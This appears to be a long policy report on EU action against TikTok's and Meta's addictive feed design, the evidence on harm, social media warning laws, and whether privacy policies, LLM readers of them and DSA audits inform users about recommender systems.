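| TikTok, "rabbit holes", 6 November 2026 | Did not adequately assess how the recommender system may cause or worsen harm through repeated recommendations | A changed For You feed |

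The Commission also found TikTok's time-management tools "easy to dismiss" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). RTÉ reported that an EU official told journalists there were "really serious shortcomings" in several of TikTok's risk reports.

The finding against Meta deals more directly with what users read. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the Commission thought the tips and mental health links in Meta's separate "safety centre" did not sufficiently reduce the risk. It wants the products themselves changed, and its example remedies for TikTok in February and Meta in July do not include a clearer warning. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram continues.

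The November finding relies on what TikTok had acknowledged. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that, according to the Commission, the company had identified some of the problems in its own risk reports but had failed to analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards. A company's lawyers might therefore want to admit less in the next report, although that is also risky because the Commission had criticised Meta for what it left out.

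TikTok rejected the November finding as firmly as the February one. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) quotes the company calling the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate". Meta's public defence on teenagers' safety relies heavily on Teen Accounts, which apply by default. These are better than reminders that almost nobody turns on, but the Commission found that even Meta's default time limits for teenagers are easy to dismiss.

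The companies also have legal arguments. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and it is debatable whether that lets the Commission tell a company to turn off a particular feature. Slaughter and May had earlier noted that a law of this kind might be expected to define the risks clearly. A company could fairly complain if the Commission fined it for neglecting indicators that were not set out in any text, although TikTok and Meta did not need guidance to notice that children were online at 3 a.m.

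### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Tests of whether TikTok draws people into harmful material have had different results. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) used French accounts that were registered as teenagers' and signalled an interest in sadness or mental health. TikTok showed them depressive videos in less than an hour of scrolling, and videos that romanticised suicide within three to four hours. The test shows what the feed can show a teenager with that interest, but not how many real teenagers have the same experience.

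*ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) collected TikTok feeds and used AI models to analyse the videos. When accounts showed an interest in a mainstream subject, such as food or beauty care, TikTok recommended more and more similar videos. For two niche interests, war and mental health, the study found no evidence of rabbit holes of extreme content.

Both results could be right, because Amnesty International was looking for dark material of any kind, while Gong and colleagues were looking for extreme material. A feed may contain dozens of mild videos about loneliness and nothing extreme, which is close to what TikTok calls concentrated content. Rabbit holes may also be shorter than the name suggests, since topics changed often in the viewing histories that Masood and colleagues collected.

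The results may also be out of date. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier tests of TikTok. This took about nine person-months because the website had changed and some of the original methods no longer worked. They ran automated accounts in pairs, with one as a control and the other differing in a single respect, such as its location, how long it watched videos or whether it liked them. Each account completed four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

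One of the original studies had found that following an account influenced the feed most. More than three years later, Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time had the strongest effect, which grew when their automated accounts watched a video for longer or more than once. They got consistent results when they repeated some tests soon afterwards, so the method was reasonably stable in the short term, but measuring personalisation differently could reverse a conclusion. When they requested the accounts' data under the GDPR, they also found signs that TikTok may have ignored some of the automated likes and follows. The same problem could affect any study that relies on automated accounts, including those that found harm.

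Showing that a feed makes people ill is harder still. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) described an internal study in which teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw over three times as much material related to eating disorders as others did. Meta's researchers stressed that this did not prove Instagram had caused the feelings. Unhappy teenagers may look for such posts, the recommender system may supply more of them, or both. TikTok staff discussed research linking more than three hours of social media a day to double the risk of poor mental health, but that link does not prove causation either.

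Platforms can settle such questions better than anyone else because they can change the feed for some users and compare them with the rest. Tubefilter (2026) reports that two US senators wrote to TikTok in August about a Bloomberg investigation. According to Bloomberg, TikTok had withheld a feed safety measure from millions of Americans, including children, to see whether it would affect revenue. Comparing users with and without a safeguard is the normal way to find out whether it works, but the senators objected that children were in the unprotected group and that TikTok, by their account, was testing the effect on its finances.

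The evidence supports saying that people who watch a lot about dieting or sadness may be shown more of it, and that this may make some of them feel worse. TikTok has already told the Commission roughly the same thing.

### Warnings written by law

In June 2024 the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, called for warning labels on social media like those on cigarettes. Only Congress can require such labels nationally, but four states have passed their own laws requiring warnings.

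| State | When the warning appears | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | To minors after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., then at least every 30 minutes | Information about effects on the developing brain and on young people's health | Due to apply from January 2026; blocked in November 2025 |
| Minnesota | Each time someone opens the platform, until they acknowledge it or leave | Follows state guidelines; must warn of possible harm to mental health and point to crisis help | Due to apply from July 2026 |
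| California | To minors at the first use each day, after three hours, and then hourly | Set out in the law | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| New York | To young users when they first meet features such as addictive feeds and autoplay, and periodically afterwards | Set by the state's mental health commissioner | Signed in December 2025 |

California's warning attributes its message to the surgeon general. It says that social media may benefit some young people but is associated with significant mental health harms and "has not been proven safe for young users". The warning does not mention personalisation. New York comes closest to addressing personalisation, because its law ties the warning to particular features, including feeds that recommend posts based on a user's data.

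Other countries have mostly chosen different measures. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Isola expects the EU's Digital Fairness Act to give consumers effective ways to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

American courts are a serious obstacle to these laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies carry its messages, though it allows more room for commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". In November 2025 a federal judge in Colorado blocked that state's law before it took effect, in a case brought by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google. The judge thought the law probably compelled companies to speak on a disputed subject. A federal appeals court had earlier refused to let Texas require health warnings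 on pornography sites, partly because the science was contested.

California's drafters seem to have anticipated this. Whatever one thinks of the science, the surgeon general did issue such a warning. The size of the label may be a bigger problem. In 2019 the appeals court that covers California blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20 per cent of advertisements for sugary drinks. California's social media warning must cover at least a quarter of the screen at first, and at least three-quarters after three hours.

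There is some evidence, mostly from tobacco, that warnings can change behaviour. In a trial published in 2016, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either graphic or text-only warnings on American smokers' cigarette packs for four weeks. Of the smokers with graphic warnings, 40 per cent tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent of those with text-only warnings. At the end of the trial, 5.7 per cent of the graphic-warning group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8 per cent of the text-only group. These effects would be worth having across millions of smokers, but the link to harm is much better established for cigarettes than for personalised feeds, and the pictures were more alarming than a sentence on a phone.

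Research on phone use suggests that interrupting people matters more than the wording of a message. David Grüning and colleagues studied 280 people who used one sec, an app that makes them wait briefly before a chosen app opens and offers them the chance to close it. They closed the chosen app 36 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, the researchers tested the parts of the intervention separately. The option to back out worked best and the wait also helped, but they did not find that the accompanying message did. The volunteers had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, so it might help other people less.

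TikTok's own figures suggest that a prompt achieves little when people can easily get past it. According to documents in Kentucky's lawsuit, a default prompt after an hour's use reduced teenagers' average time in the app from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A lawsuit filing that Chapman and Steinberg cite gives a larger effect for screen-time tools, about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, possibly because it covers more tools.

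Under California's law, minors who reach three hours of use will see a warning that lasts at least 30 seconds and can't be skipped. If they then put the phone down, researchers will have trouble telling whether the message or the interruption caused them to stop.

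## How much users learn from privacy policies

A privacy policy doesn't interrupt people when they open an app, as a full-screen warning does. The policy informs users only if they open it, read it, understand it and remember enough to act on it. Researchers have tested each of these steps, and most people never open one.

### Who opens the policy

In the best-known test, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*) asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74 per cent used a quick-join button to skip the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about half an hour to read at a normal speed. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms included trick clauses, one of which gave the company each user's first-born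 child, and 98 per cent of participants missed them.

NameDrop's users had little at stake. They were undergraduates in a single communications class, as the law professor Jeff Sovern notes, and no court would enforce the clause. When the two researchers repeated the exercise with older adults, 83 per cent accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ".

Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed the browsing of about 48,000 households for a study published in 2014. They found that only one or two of every thousand people who shopped for software online opened the licence agreement.

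Platforms could publish how many people open their privacy policies, but they rarely do. Facebook told the UK's competition authority that it could not determine how many people opened its data policy when they first used its services, according to *Appendix K* of the authority's 2020 study of online platforms. All six social platforms in that study treated completing sign-up as acceptance of the terms. Fewer than 5 per cent of users opened Google's or Facebook's privacy settings, and the average visit to Google's privacy page lasted 47 seconds.

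People don't claim to be keen readers of privacy policies either. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), participants rated their motivation to read them before using a service at an average of 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 10.

### How long reading would take

In the mid-2000s Aleecia McDonald, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked her professor, Lorrie Cranor, what would happen if everyone read every privacy policy. Cranor's first reply was "Don't be ridiculous", according to Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*. They worked it out anyway. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, used a simple formula:

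total time = internet users × time to read one policy × websites each person visits in a year

The policies of the 75 most popular websites averaged about 2,500 words, which takes 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The shortest had 144 words and the longest 7,669, according to Out-Law News, a law firm's news service. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* reports that an average American visited 1,462 websites a year and would have needed 244 hours to read their policies, or 40 minutes a day. Counting leisure at a quarter of the average wage and working hours at twice the wage, McDonald and Cranor valued this time at about $781 billion a year nationally, far more than the online advertising market was worth.

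Nobody expected people to do this, and the estimate is now 18 years old. People now spend much of the time they once spread over many websites on a few apps, but the policies have grown. In January 2026, Aryal, Saha and colleagues collected the policies of ten leading free Android apps, including TikTok, Instagram and ChatGPT, for *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026). The policies totalled 52,601 words.

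| Sample | Average length of a privacy policy | Time at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 75 most popular websites, 2008 | 2,500 words | 10 minutes |
| Five policies covering six social platforms, 2020 | 4,360 words | 17 minutes |
| Ten leading free apps, 2026 | 5,260 words | 21 minutes |

The three samples differ, so the table shows the direction of change better than the rate. Studies that follow the same kind of document over time also find that policies are getting longer. In 2021, Ryan Amos and colleagues analysed more than a million policies and found that the typical length had doubled in twenty years, while the reading level had risen by a full school grade. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, gives averages from 1,522 to 3,057 words in four studies and also reports substantial growth. The law is part of the cause, because companies have lengthened their policies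 to satisfy several sets of rules at once (*Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies*, 2025).

These counts leave out the pages that a policy links to. Suppose that linked pages add as much text again, so that a service has 10,520 words to read. That is probably cautious, since in 2020 Facebook's terms and cookie policy added 5,600 words to a data policy of 4,500. For a person with 30 services, the sum is:

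10,520 words ÷ 250 words a minute × 30 services = 1,262 minutes, or about 21 hours

That is far below 244 hours, mainly because it covers 30 services rather than 1,462 websites. It averages 24 minutes a week over a year, plus time to reread policies when companies change them. A determined person could manage this but would not necessarily learn much.

### Understanding and remembering

Researchers often rate the difficulty of a policy with the Flesch reading ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

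score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In *Appendix K*, the six social platforms scored between 38.7 (Twitter) and 48.7 (Snapchat), where higher scores mean easier text. All six scores fall in the band labelled difficult. The ten policies from 2026 average 27 words a sentence.

The readability score doesn't measure how much information a sentence gives. "We may use your data to show you things you like" scores 103, above the scale's intended maximum of 100. A child could read the sentence, but it doesn't explain which data the company uses or what it does with them.

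Testing readers is more informative than scoring texts. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents had to scroll to the end of the app's privacy policy, then answer six questions about it without looking back. The researchers counted five correct answers as understanding.

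Parents who saw the policy as plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it. They answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and only 17 per cent of them reached the threshold. Yet 82 per cent said afterwards that they understood the app's privacy terms. Of the 1,207 people who started the study, 914 never finished, mostly because they left early. The results may therefore not represent parents in general, though the least patient people were probably among those who left.

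The eye-tracking study *Designing for Understanding* (2026) recorded similar times, with people looking at a policy for an average of 6 to 8 seconds, depending on its layout. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Nili Steinfeld, published in 2016, participants read the policy fairly carefully when it appeared by default, but most skipped it when they could.

Few studies test what people remember after the study session ends. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, told the competition authority that even people with an incentive to learn the key terms recalled only 40 to 60 per cent of them. People who forget about half the key terms within minutes are unlikely to remember them months later, when a surprising video appears in their feed.

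Some people wrongly conclude, without opening a company's privacy policy, that having one means the company protects their data. *Privacy Expectations of Social Media Users*, by Custers, van der Hof and Schermer, cites a 2005 study by Joseph Turow that found this belief among consumers.

Careful readers can also be misled. According to *SoK*, one analysis of 11,430 policies found a contradiction in 14.2 per cent of them. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) describes how people use headings to decide what to skip. A heading such as "Your California Privacy Rights" leads people outside California to skip the section, even if it contains facts that apply to them. Meta's one line about inferred information is in its notice for US residents, where a reader in Lisbon has no reason to look.

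### What a reader can do next

Someone who understands a privacy policy still needs a way to act on it. The controls on the platforms in *Appendix K* generally let people influence how companies used their data and which ads they saw, but did not stop companies from collecting the data.

In 2020 the European Commission asked the public whether they could find out enough about why platforms recommended particular content to them. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, sorted the answers and counted 583 that described the information as insufficient and 58 that found it at least partly sufficient. The ratio overstates public discontent, because people who respond to official consultations tend to have complaints. Still, many respondents had looked for explanations and found them vague, misleading or too hard to understand.

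Users can also pick a better service, but that requires comparing several. *The Privacy Jungle* (Bonneau and Preibusch, February 2009) checked 45 social networks against 260 criteria and found wide differences in privacy that the sites hardly advertised. Its economic explanation is that a small group of users cares intensely about privacy and will criticise a site that neglects it, while most users think about privacy only when something reminds them. On this account, a site does best by offering good controls without drawing attention to them.

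People do use privacy comparisons when somebody else makes them easy. In an experiment published in 2011, Janice Tsai and colleagues added privacy ratings to the results of a shopping search engine. Participants tended to buy from the shops with better ratings, and paid about 60 cents more on purchases of about $15. Instagram users have less choice than people shopping for batteries, who can buy the same ones from many shops, because no other company offers an equivalent service with the same friends on it.

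### Three arguments against relying on notices

Some scholars conclude that these failures are built into the method. In 2011 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described what she called the transparency paradox:

1. To decide sensibly, people need to know how their data will move, including who receives them, on what conditions and with what exceptions.
2. A notice that covers all of this is too long and technical for most people to read or understand.
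3. A notice that people will read has to leave most of it out.
4. The missing details are often the ones that matter.

A notice therefore cannot be both readable and sufficient. The fourth premise is the most open to question, because a summary would be enough if the details rarely affected anyone's decision. Some short statements are very informative, such as Snap's promise not to use private messages for personalisation. But the premise holds up well for feeds, because a short list of signals leaves out the weights that decide the order.

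Nissenbaum proposes relying on the expectations that already govern each part of life. Patients know without reading anything that a doctor may send their records to a specialist but not to an employer. If the law held companies to such expectations, a notice would need to cover only the exceptions, and could be short without hiding much. This is difficult to apply to feeds because they are new and people disagree about what to expect from them.

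The law professor Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that even a patient, rational reader could not manage their privacy well under the present system. He calls this system privacy self-management, because it leaves each person to weigh the harms and benefits of each disclosure. There are too many organisations for anyone to do this with all of them. Harm also tends to come from combining pieces of data that are harmless separately, and nobody can foresee the combinations when they agree to hand over one piece. People also decide only once, at the start, about harms that may come years later or affect somebody else.

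The evidence on inferences supports Solove's point about combinations. Facebook users who liked a musician or a brand of crisps could not have known that these likes would help a model predict their sexual orientation. His point about numbers applies less to feeds, since most people use only a handful and can see what happens in them. Solove wants to keep consent. He worries that laws overriding people's choices "for their own good" would take away the freedom that privacy law is meant to protect, and he calls this the consent dilemma.

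Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest attack on disclosure rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), which covers mortgages, medical consent, insurance and much else as well as privacy. They argue that a disclosure rule works only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies provide it honestly, and people notice it, read it, understand it and make a better decision because of it.

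A rough calculation suggests that few people get as far as understanding a privacy policy. In the NameDrop experiment, 26 per cent of people did not skip the policy. In a separate group, 17 per cent of parents who scrolled through a plain policy understood it. If both rates applied to the same group, between 4 and 5 per cent would understand the policy. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different people and different texts. It also leaves out whether people used what they understood to make a decision.

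Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that simplification can help, because the subjects are complicated and each new disclosure competes with all the others for attention. They add that lawmakers like disclosure rules because they are cheap and uncontroversial, so these rules can take the place of ones that would do more. This is hard to prove in general. The EU, for example, passed its rules on explaining recommender systems in the same law that requires very large platforms to reduce the risks those systems create.

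### Other readers

Defenders of privacy policies reply that regulators use them too. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission found that 92 per cent of commercial websites collected data and only 14 per cent gave comprehensive notice of how they used it. America had no general privacy law, but the commission could act against deception. McDonald and Cranor explain that a company did not strictly have to publish a policy, but if it did, the commission could hold it to every statement. Cartmanager, a shopping-cart software company, had no policy of its own and rented out customer lists. The commission acted against it because the shops that used its software had promised not to sell their customers' data.

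European regulators use policies in a similar way, as in the Dutch fine against Netflix and part of the Irish fines against Meta. Journalists and groups such as Open Terms Archive alert the public to changes that few users would notice. None of this requires ordinary users to read the policies, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's chain leaves out much of the good that a published policy does.

The reply has limits, because a regulator cannot hold a company to a sentence that commits it to nothing. It also leaves the problem of consent unsolved, because if a company needs a person's informed agreement to use their data, a regulator's understanding of the policy cannot replace that person's.

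### Layers, labels and better timing

Others blame the format. The law firm Hunton & Williams popularised the layered notice, a one-screen summary that links to the full policy. Microsoft, IBM and Procter & Gamble all had one by 2005. In 2009, McDonald, Cranor and two colleagues published *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, an experiment with 749 internet users. People answered questions faster with layered notices than with ordinary text, but less accurately. The study also found that policies with better readability scores did not produce better answers.

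Modern privacy policies have the same problem. In *Designing for Understanding*, people spent no longer on a policy with collapsible sections than on one long page. Facebook's layered policy in 2020 was still long. *Appendix K* criticises such policies for not always highlighting important points, such as how the company uses data for advertising.

Standardised labels do better than ordinary policies in experiments. In 2010 Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues found that people answered questions about companies' practices more accurately when they used a table modelled on food nutrition labels. How well labels work in practice depends on what companies put in them, and *SoK* lists vagueness among their faults. When Hana Habib and colleagues tested icons for California's privacy opt-outs in 2021, most did poorly without a short text beside them.

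Timing may matter more than format, because people see a privacy policy at sign-up, when they are trying to do something else. In a 2015 field study, Hazim Almuhimedi and colleagues sent 23 Android users daily messages about how often their apps had collected data, for example that apps had shared their location 5,398 times in two weeks. After receiving the messages, 95 per cent reviewed their apps' permissions and 58 per cent restricted some of them. The sample was very small, but the messages gave people information about their own data and a way to act on it, which privacy policies rarely do. TikTok's "Why this video" is also well timed, but its accuracy is weak.

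Ma and colleagues tested how much people could learn from a privacy policy if the sign-up screen made them slow down. Five groups of parents saw improved versions of the policy.

- **Highlighting.** The marked passages contained every answer in the quiz, but parents scored 54 per cent, against 52 per cent for plain text.
- **Short explanations beside the highlights.** These made no difference to the first score, which was also 54 per cent.
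- **One section per page, with a five-second minimum.** The average score rose to 63 per cent, and 31 per cent of parents reached the threshold.
- **The same pages with explanations added.** The score fell back to 52 per cent, possibly because there was more to read.
- **A slide summary after the full text.** The average was 60 per cent, and 42 per cent of parents reached the threshold, the highest share of any group.

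None of these versions was reliably better than plain text after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Parents in three groups had to pass the quiz before they could consent, and those who failed got a second attempt. Two-thirds of those who retook it improved, but 84 of the 151 parents in these groups failed both times. Few companies would willingly turn away more than half of their new users, and similar quizzes on many services would add to the choice fatigue that worried the Dutch judges.

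### Language models as readers

The idea of software that reads privacy policies for people is older than language models. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard from the early 2000s, let websites publish their policies in code that a browser could compare with the user's wishes. Popular browsers supported it, but most people had never heard of it, and in 2010 Pedro Leon and colleagues found errors in the code on about a third of the 33,000 websites they checked. A language model avoids these coding errors because it works from the policy's ordinary text.

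Aryal and colleagues gave their ten policies to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with either a simple instruction like one an ordinary user might type or a detailed one with definitions. The models were good at checking whether a policy contained the items that Article 13 of the GDPR requires. The best result was 94 per cent on a measure that combines false alarms and omissions, compared with 48 per cent for an older specialized program.

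The models were much worse at finding contradictions. The researchers confirmed only 18 of about 120 that the models reported. Only 9 per cent of GPT-5.2's findings were right with the bare instruction, and 26 per cent with the detailed one. One false alarm came from WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for Europeans and an American one for enquiries. A real contradiction came from TikTok's policy, where the company says it does not share personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising" but says in a long sentence elsewhere that it shares information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. The older programs found no real contradictions.

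The test most relevant to users measured how well the models identified what a company collects and shares. On ten older policies that legal experts had labelled by hand, about 82 per cent of the models' labels for data collection matched the experts', as did 91 per cent of their labels for sharing, but the models missed about 29 per cent of what the experts had marked in each category. A person who asked "who gets my data?" could therefore get an answer that was mostly right but seriously incomplete, with no sign of what was missing.

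Some of these misses are disagreements, since experts also label policies differently. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), researchers and a model gave the same answers more than 80 per cent of the time on three of four questions about online shops' policies. Some of the differences were the researchers' mistakes, typically because a policy was long or had a statement in the wrong section. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since January, which probably make fewer errors. For most users, a fair comparison is with ten seconds of scrolling rather than an expert's careful reading, and even the older models are a large improvement on that.

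People seem interested in tools that explain privacy policies, but wary of them. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, tested a browser extension that rates a site's policy and answers questions about it. Their 22 participants became more aware of privacy but found it hard to trust the tool. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) reports similar concerns about an LLM assistant, including that it might invent answers and that companies might write policies to mislead it. The researchers then changed the assistant so that it answered some questions that went beyond the policy by explaining that the policy did not give enough context.

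### What better wording can fix

What any reader can learn from a privacy policy is limited by what the company is willing to commit to. Better writing can replace "cross-context behavioral advertising" with "ads based on what you do in other apps", move a statement about inferences out of a regional annex, and put the unusual uses of data first. But a company can change "could include" to "uses" only if it is willing to be held to the new wording.

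Only the company can add facts that are missing from its privacy policy. Meta's policy does not give the weight of viewing time in the feed, so users could not learn it from a version rewritten by a lawyer or GPT-5.2, or from a set of slides based on the policy.

Clearer wording does not give users a choice. However clearly Meta explained its use of AI conversations, Americans who objected could only stop using the assistant. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, parents in three groups could consent whatever they scored on the quiz. Of those who passed, 96.9 per cent agreed to the policy, compared with 97.3 per cent of those who failed. The app was imaginary, so parents lost nothing by refusing, and those who understood the terms may have found them acceptable. On a platform where refusing means losing touch with friends, agreement would be even weaker evidence that people liked the terms.

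## How auditors and regulators check the disclosures

Users cannot check most of what platforms tell them about ranking, because the ranking happens on the company's servers. Under the DSA, independent auditors examine each very large platform every year, and the European Commission can demand information, open investigations and impose fines. So far they have established that explanations exist, but not how much an explanation has to contain.

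### The yearly audit

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large platforms pay for an audit of whether they comply with the law, including its rules on recommender systems. The platform chooses the auditor, much as listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, the DSA bans fees that depend on the result and bars auditors who sold the platform related consulting in the previous 12 months. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) still see a risk that auditors become dependent on their clients, and note that alternatives such as publicly funded auditors have received little attention.

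For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. One negative opinion makes the overall result negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company must either make them or explain why it won't. The company then publishes the report.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks on matters other than past financial accounts. Auditors read records, question staff, watch them carry out a procedure, repeat the procedure themselves, or seek confirmation from third parties. These methods suit a rule that stays the same, such as one requiring two managers to approve each payment. Solarova and colleagues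 argue that the methods suit a recommender system badly, because it keeps learning from new data.

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, point out that the EU's detailed audit rules count experiments and checks of algorithms as tests, and that auditors must justify the samples they use. But testing is compulsory only if the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after other procedures. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, thinks the published research on recommender systems should be enough to raise such doubts. EY, KPMG and Deloitte instead declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms.

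EY compared YouTube's model documentation and code with the main parameters YouTube published, and reported that they matched. This is one of the most direct checks of an explanation in the first round of audits, but readers cannot repeat it from the public report.

### Companies define the words

An auditor needs a definition of "main parameters" to check whether a platform has disclosed them. The DSA gives only a partial definition, so most platforms wrote their own. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the definitions in the first round of audits.

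| Words in the DSA | How platforms defined them |
|---|---|
| "Main parameters" | TikTok: "broad categories of signals"; Snap: "primary factors determining output"; Pinterest: those "most significant in determining" recommendations; Google and X: left open |
| "Plain and intelligible language" | TikTok: written for a general audience with varying technical skills; Snap: straightforward vocabulary; Pinterest: free of acronyms and technical terms |
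| "Directly and easily accessible" | Facebook: easy-to-find entry points; Snap: available to all users; Pinterest: shown as a pop-up and reachable with one click; TikTok: blacked out in the public report |

The result of a check can depend on which definition is used. In the earlier example with two posts, the company could meet TikTok's definition by listing likes, replies and viewing, whichever set of weights it used. Snap's definition would require it to name completed views under one set of weights and likes under the other, because those contribute most to the scores.

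Holznagel found that EY audited Facebook against the text of the law and Meta's own definitions, where Meta had any. EY and Meta had agreed in writing that EY would not interpret the law. Holznagel objects that an auditor who works this way measures a company against the company's own reading of its duties.

EY's audit of Facebook's feed without profiling shows what an audit can miss. EY reported that users could directly and easily choose their preferred feed at any time. In October 2025 the Amsterdam court found that Meta had breached the articles EY assessed, because its apps kept undoing users' choice. The audit covered an earlier period, but campaigners had already complained about the problem. An auditor who had worked out what an effective choice requires would probably have looked for it.

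Holznagel and Chapman propose different remedies. Chapman wants regulators, platforms and civil society to agree on common definitions of the most important terms. Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves and accepts that they will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. A court or the Commission could settle those disagreements, but until then users could not compare one platform's audit result with another's.

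### Did changing the setting change the feed?

The auditors also used different methods to check the controls over recommendations, even when they worked for the same firm.

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Pinterest | EY | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
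| Snapchat | EY | Checked whether staff had tested and approved a sample of systems under the company's own policies |
| Facebook | EY | Looked at the public description of the system and a sample of changes, apparently working from documents |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not establish that changing the options had the right effect throughout the audit period |
| X | FTI Consulting | Planned tests but lacked the resources to carry them out |

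Chapman considers YouTube's test the strongest of those he compared, because it looked at results. But Solarova and colleagues point out that EY did not report the size of the effect. Even a setting that replaced one video in a hundred would have influenced the recommendations.

Solarova and colleagues read the first audit reports for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. They compared the checks on recommender settings, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, although the services differ. TikTok's auditors admitted what they could not establish and gave negative conclusions on those points, while auditors of other platforms reached positive conclusions based on unsupported claims.

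Only two firms produced these four reports, so KPMG may simply have been stricter than EY. The public versions also leave out confidential annexes, which may contain some of the missing evidence.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also use simulated users, as the researchers who tested TikTok did. For example, auditors would register one group of accounts as aged 14 to 17 and another as aged 18 to 25, with the same spread of interests. Each simulated user would spend up to an hour a day on the platform for 20 days. If the younger group did not see significantly fewer advertisements matching its interests, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

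Finding no difference between the age groups does not prove that a platform profiles young users for advertising, because a small test can miss a real difference and a platform that profiled nobody would also show none. It would be better to compare young accounts that have a clear interest, such as gaming, with young accounts that have none. A similar test would work for a feed that is supposed to run without profiling. Accounts with opposite interests would all switch to it, and if their feeds still followed those interests, the profiling had not stopped.

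Simulated users can also catch false explanations. Researchers used them to discover that TikTok was citing comments that an account had never made. But simulated users reveal nothing about a company's staffing, policies or record-keeping, which auditors must also examine. Each platform needs its own software, scripted accounts behave less naturally than people do, and researchers have had trouble repeating earlier studies. Solarova and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary audits.

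### What changed in the second round

The second round of audit reports appeared in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 of them. None of the opinions on the recommender duties were negative, compared with between 13 and 25 per cent in the first round. At least 70 per cent of the opinions on each duty were positive without comments.

According to KPMG, the comments show that many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight and prioritise their parameters, which is close to the core of Article 27. A platform can therefore pass the audit while leaving users unable to tell which signal matters most. KPMG is TikTok's auditor, and its study counts audit opinions without testing whether they were right, so the improvement may reflect better paperwork more than better explanations.

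X's result deserves particular caution. FTI Consulting, its first auditor, gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks, partly because X had not properly examined the influence of its recommender system. Albert reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and then hired another firm, BDO. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

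BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives X positive opinions on all three parts of Article 27. BDO questioned staff, read the terms and the page they link to, and concluded that X had set out its most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. BDO accepted a link, although the law requires the explanation to be in the terms themselves. Within months of the period BDO examined, the two researchers who audited X's code could not find the weights its feed was using.

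BDO gave no opinion on ten other provisions, including those on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating X under them. EY and KPMG had done the same for several platforms in the first round. The firms argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding opinions, and points out that FTI gave them while an investigation was open. The practice has mattered less for explanations of ranking, since auditors generally gave opinions on Article 27. But it means that auditors don't assess the risks of a feed in the cases that worry the Commission most.

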